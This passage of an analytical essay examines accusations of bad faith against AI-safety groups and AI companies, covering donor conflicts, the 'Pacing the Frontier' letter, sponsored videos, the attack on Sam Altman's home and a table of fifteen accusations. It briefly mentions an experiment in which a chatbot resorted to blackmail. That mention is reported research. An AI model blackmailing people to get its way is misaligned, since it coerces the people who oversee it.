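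Bass (2026) made a more specific claim in a post of 14 September. He says the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, rose in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He also says Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety field, including METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concludes that none of these organisations can risk Anthropic failing. If his figures are right, that is a real conflict of interest. But his claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" contradicts his own account that the money comes from an investor's foundation.

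The same investors also fund people whose goals would destroy the value of their shares. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, according to the newsletter Amuse on X, yet his Survival and Flourishing Fund and Moskovitz are among MIRI's largest donors. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would leave Anthropic without new models to sell, so an investor trying to raise Anthropic's share price by spreading fear would be unlikely to fund MIRI. The investments could still have a milder influence on other groups by making them reluctant to criticise a company that their donors partly own.

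Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR's politics instead, describing "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its evidence includes the chief executive's past support for open borders and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. None of this is relevant to whether METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face were correct.

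### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after that attack, 1,300 employees of America's leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, called the letter part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown.

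Some of the Review's facts are correct. The non-profits did not hide their help, and Encode discloses that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports it. Amuse on X reports that the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. Neither publication gives Encode's total budget, so readers can't tell how much Encode depends on that money.

Other claims are weaker:

- The Review says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, another of Encode's supporters. Anthony Aguirre is its president and chief executive, as Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) makes clear.
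- It connects Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to Bankman-Fried through $17.9 million that FTX's charitable fund gave to Longview Philanthropy. Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, but FTX collapsed in 2022.
- Five times, it cites an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence of membership in the network. Anyone can open one.

The Review missed a closer tie between Hedley and Amodei. Amodei hired Hedley in 2017, when both worked at OpenAI, according to a New Yorker report that Scott Alexander cites on Astral Codex Ten. Hedley soon proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. An accuser could use their history to link the letter to Amodei. But his early proposal also means that Hedley wanted AI companies to coordinate nine years before the attack on Hugging Face, so he didn't need a secret motive to ask for it in 2026.

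The Review concedes that a slowdown "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", but asks whether safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives". The only motive it suggests is influence over the debate about AI safety, which every advocacy group wants.

The Review and Amuse on X also find the publicity for Coxon's resignation suspicious. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before he announced it, and professional campaigners shared his post within 15 minutes. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Somebody evidently planned the announcement, but a person who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also want press coverage. Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic planning to leave this way. Coxon says he worked with no one, and Amuse on X,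 which sides with Sacks, admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

### Paid videos and funded journalism

The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were paying and training people who make online videos. The report, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 video and other media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, about a thousandth of Weiss-Blatt's total.

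ControlAI got far more views from paid collaborations and sponsorships than from its own channel. The channel's videos in 2025 and 2026 drew a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

The Post attributed the accusation of bad faith to super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) with backing from Meta, OpenAI and others, and its reporters made no such accusation themselves. These committees say that "doomers" promote regulation that will favour Anthropic. The accusation fits ControlAI badly, because a ban on superintelligence would bind Anthropic as much as its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Post that campaigners aren't trying to help AI companies, but he thinks many of them are too cosy with the companies and too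 reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. His criticism applies to moderate groups rather than those demanding a ban.

Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said he leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI paid to reach the audience of someone who doubts its central claim. Critics can reasonably worry about sponsoring people to spread a message they don't believe, though Green evidently felt free to say that he disagreed. Creators can also exaggerate without a sponsor's encouragement. Drew Spartz made a video about a chatbot that resorted to blackmail in an experiment. It flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a word he based on a detail in the research paper, and then it drew 10 million views.

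Journalists face a similar accusation. In *Follow The Money* (2026), Freedom Bunker complains that Moskovitz's philanthropy is the main funder of the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and gave $480,000 towards a podcast made with the broadcaster NPR. The site shows where the money came from but offers no evidence that a donor chose a story.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco house. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal officials say he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and stated his plan to kill Altman.

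Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a less direct accusation, of recklessness rather than lying. He said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, 2026). He named no group, and he also criticised people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes.

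His company was in a weak position to complain because Altman had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Gizmodo argued that AI executives' warnings had been partly "a sales tactic", and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had started the heated rhetoric.

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's residence a "PauseAI member" and the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the man had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from December 2025 that said "it's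 time to actually act". Since anyone could join the server, Tan's description of him as a member is misleading.

The warnings may still be relevant to what happened. A blog in the suspect's name discussed human extinction and MIRI's book. According to NonZero Newsletter, Weiss-Blatt read some of his chat messages and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process". Other critics blamed a whole movement for what one man allegedly did. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) claimed that "AI doomers" had begun attacking technology companies, and The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* said that the movement's followers were acting on its beliefs.

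A group that talked only about nearer harms could face the same charge. Days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton had counted at least six cases in one year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

Extinction warnings carry an extra danger, however, because someone who thinks everyone is about to die can justify almost anything. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, refused to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to take extreme action, and he wanted a continuing effort to prevent this. PauseAI says that without peaceful movements, frightened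 people would act alone. That is plausible, but if the charges are true, this man attacked even though he had found a peaceful movement.

### Fifteen accusations

These are prominent examples rather than a random sample. Each row gives only the main charge.

| Date | Accuser and interest | Target | How the target frames risk | Charge | Evidence offered | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Naked Capitalism, a blog critical of corporate influence | Donor-funded advisers in Washington | Varies | Regulatory capture | Advisers' overlapping roles | — |
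| 2025 | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, authors of a book on AI hype | Malo Bourgon of MIRI | Extinction | Product hype | He wants funding for his institute | MIRI lost money on its book |
| October 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser and investor | Anthropic | Extinction and nearer harms, while selling AI | Regulatory capture | Clark's essay, state bills | Small developers are exempt |
| November 2025 | David Sacks | Hundreds of donor-funded groups | Varies | Coordinated funding | Weiss-Blatt's map, polls | Open Philanthropy calls its work nonpartisan |
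| April 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI executive | "Doomers" | Extinction | Incitement | Attack on Altman's home | Companies gave the same warnings |
| April 2026 | Garry Tan, start-up investor | PauseAI | Extinction | Incitement | Suspect's chat account | He had no role in the group |
| April 2026 | Super PACs with backing from Meta, OpenAI and others | AI safety groups | Varies | Regulatory capture | Donors who also invested in Anthropic | Kokotajlo denies that they aim to help companies |
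| September 2026 | Bass, a critic of Anthropic | METR, Tarbell Center | Model tests, journalism | Coordinated funding | Good Ventures' Anthropic shares | — |
| September 2026 | Foundation for Freedom Online, a critic of online censorship | METR | Model tests | Hidden agenda | Staff politics, work with RAND | — |
| September 2026 | A Trump political adviser | Effective altruists, Amodei | Extinction | Coordinated funding | Family and philanthropic ties | Anthropic's leaders disown the movement |
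| September 2026 | The Dossier, opposed to AI regulation | Effective altruists, Anthropic | Extinction | Regulatory capture | Calls for approved outside evaluators | — |
| Autumn 2026 | The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication | Encode, Guidelight, METR | Varies | Hidden agenda | Grants, careers, timing | The letter calls Encode and Guidelight independent |
| Autumn 2026 | Prospect, more concerned about present harms | AI companies | Extinction, while selling AI | Product hype | Uncritical news coverage | The warnings predate the companies |
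| November 2026 | Freedom Bunker, a partisan news site | Tarbell Center, Transformer, a podcast | Journalism | Paid messengers | Grants traced to Moskovitz | Transformer names its main funder |
| December 2026 | Hot Air, a conservative site | Anthropic | Extinction, while selling AI | Regulatory capture | Ties to likely evaluators | Small developers are exempt |

### Whether openness protects a group

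The prediction holds up fairly well for accusations of a hidden agenda. The two accusations of that kind are against METR, Encode and Guidelight, none of which is known for opening with the claim that AI will kill everyone. Among the groups that state extinction risk outright, accusers name only MIRI's chief executive and PauseAI, and they accuse them of hype and incitement.

Two accusations are very few, though, and accusers may prefer more influential targets. METR's tests matter to AI companies, and Encode has helped to pass a law. A couple of reviewers of MIRI's book also questioned its authors' good faith. And the letter that the Stanford Review found suspicious included an explicit request for a slowdown, but this didn't protect Encode or Guidelight.

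The Dossier changed its accusation against "doomers" but remained hostile to them. Its earlier essay that September said that they had posed as neutral experts while "quietly advancing a hyper political project". On 30 September, The Dossier granted that most of them are "genuinely sincere" about the risk and said that the public wasn't witnessing a secret conspiracy. It divided them into an ideological camp of Bay Area effective altruists and a corporate camp led by Anthropic, and argued that both want to control AI for their own circle.

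That is a poor description of MIRI, which wants governments to stop everyone, including its own allies, from building superintelligence. The Dossier answers that if a halt proves impossible, the ideological camp would settle for having like-minded people in charge, but it quotes nobody who says so. Once a critic concedes that a group is sincere, much of the remaining argument is about who should regulate AI. A group can answer that in public more easily than it can prove its private beliefs. Openness therefore seems to have some influence on what opponents accuse a group of, and less on whether they attack it.

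Leading with other concerns does not protect a group from accusations about its donors. Tallinn's fund has supported both MIRI, which warns of extinction, and Encode, which is better known for state transparency laws.

So far the accusations haven't obviously hurt the message with the public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its attacks. Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins probably explain much of that growth. The accusations may do more damage among officials. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit focused on fairness and accountability in AI, told the Post that policymakers had begun to treat AI safety as something to either embrace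 or resist.

### Two replies to the charges against companies

Alexander gives the fullest answer to the claim that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or win favourable rules. He first points to people with nothing to sell, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others risked losing money so that they could speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

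Alexander also shows that company leaders feared AI before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and more than seven years before Anthropic was founded. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence ten months before he started OpenAI.

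This is strong evidence against the claim that the companies made up the danger to sell products, but much weaker evidence against the accusation of regulatory capture. In the same 2015 text, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone with that hope can sincerely fear superintelligence and still want rules that help his own company. Amodei's belief earned him nothing in 2013, but it may be worth a great deal to him now. And academics who said in a survey that they fear extinction did not thereby endorse Anthropic's proposals.

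Several accusers already allow that the people they accuse may be sincere. Prospect writes that technology leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves", and Amuse on X says of the researchers that "sincerity is not the test".

TheZvi argues that a company that wanted to use fear as marketing should be glad to let its staff spread it. But AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, he writes, and some Anthropic employees lack permission to do so. Interviews on the subject published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control, therefore come mostly from people who have left their companies.

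That is evidence against a simple version of the hype charge. But a company could also restrain its staff so that its chief executive controls the message, as companies do on most subjects. The restraint is also far from complete, since 1,300 employees signed the July letter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Amuse on X reports that the company hasn't disavowed him.

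### What disclosure can answer

Better disclosure would settle some of these disputes. Encode could publish its budget, which would show whether $516,000 is a tenth of its income or most of it. METR could say how much of its money comes from people who own Anthropic shares. ControlAI could publish its sponsorship contracts, so viewers would know whether it approves scripts.

Disclosing funding doesn't show why a donor gives or whether the recipient believes what it says. Transformer's ethics page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, and the accusations have continued. Freedom Bunker also complains that Transformer's article calling for Huang to resign from Nvidia carried no note about funding. Transformer promises such a note only when it writes about its funders, and Nvidia isn't one of them. But a reader might still want to know that Transformer's main funder was an early investor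 in Anthropic, which has lobbied for limits on exports of the advanced chips Nvidia sells.

Publishing a list of donors also helps accusers. The Stanford Review used Encode's disclosed supporters against the group. Distancing oneself from a known tie may be worse. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes her husband as one of the movement's leading proponents, and the memo that circulated in the White House cited the family connection as part of its case.

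The charge of regulatory capture depends more on the text of the law than on who paid for the campaign. To judge whether SB 53 favours Anthropic, someone would have to work out what the law costs companies of different sizes and whether a cheaper rule would make people just as safe.
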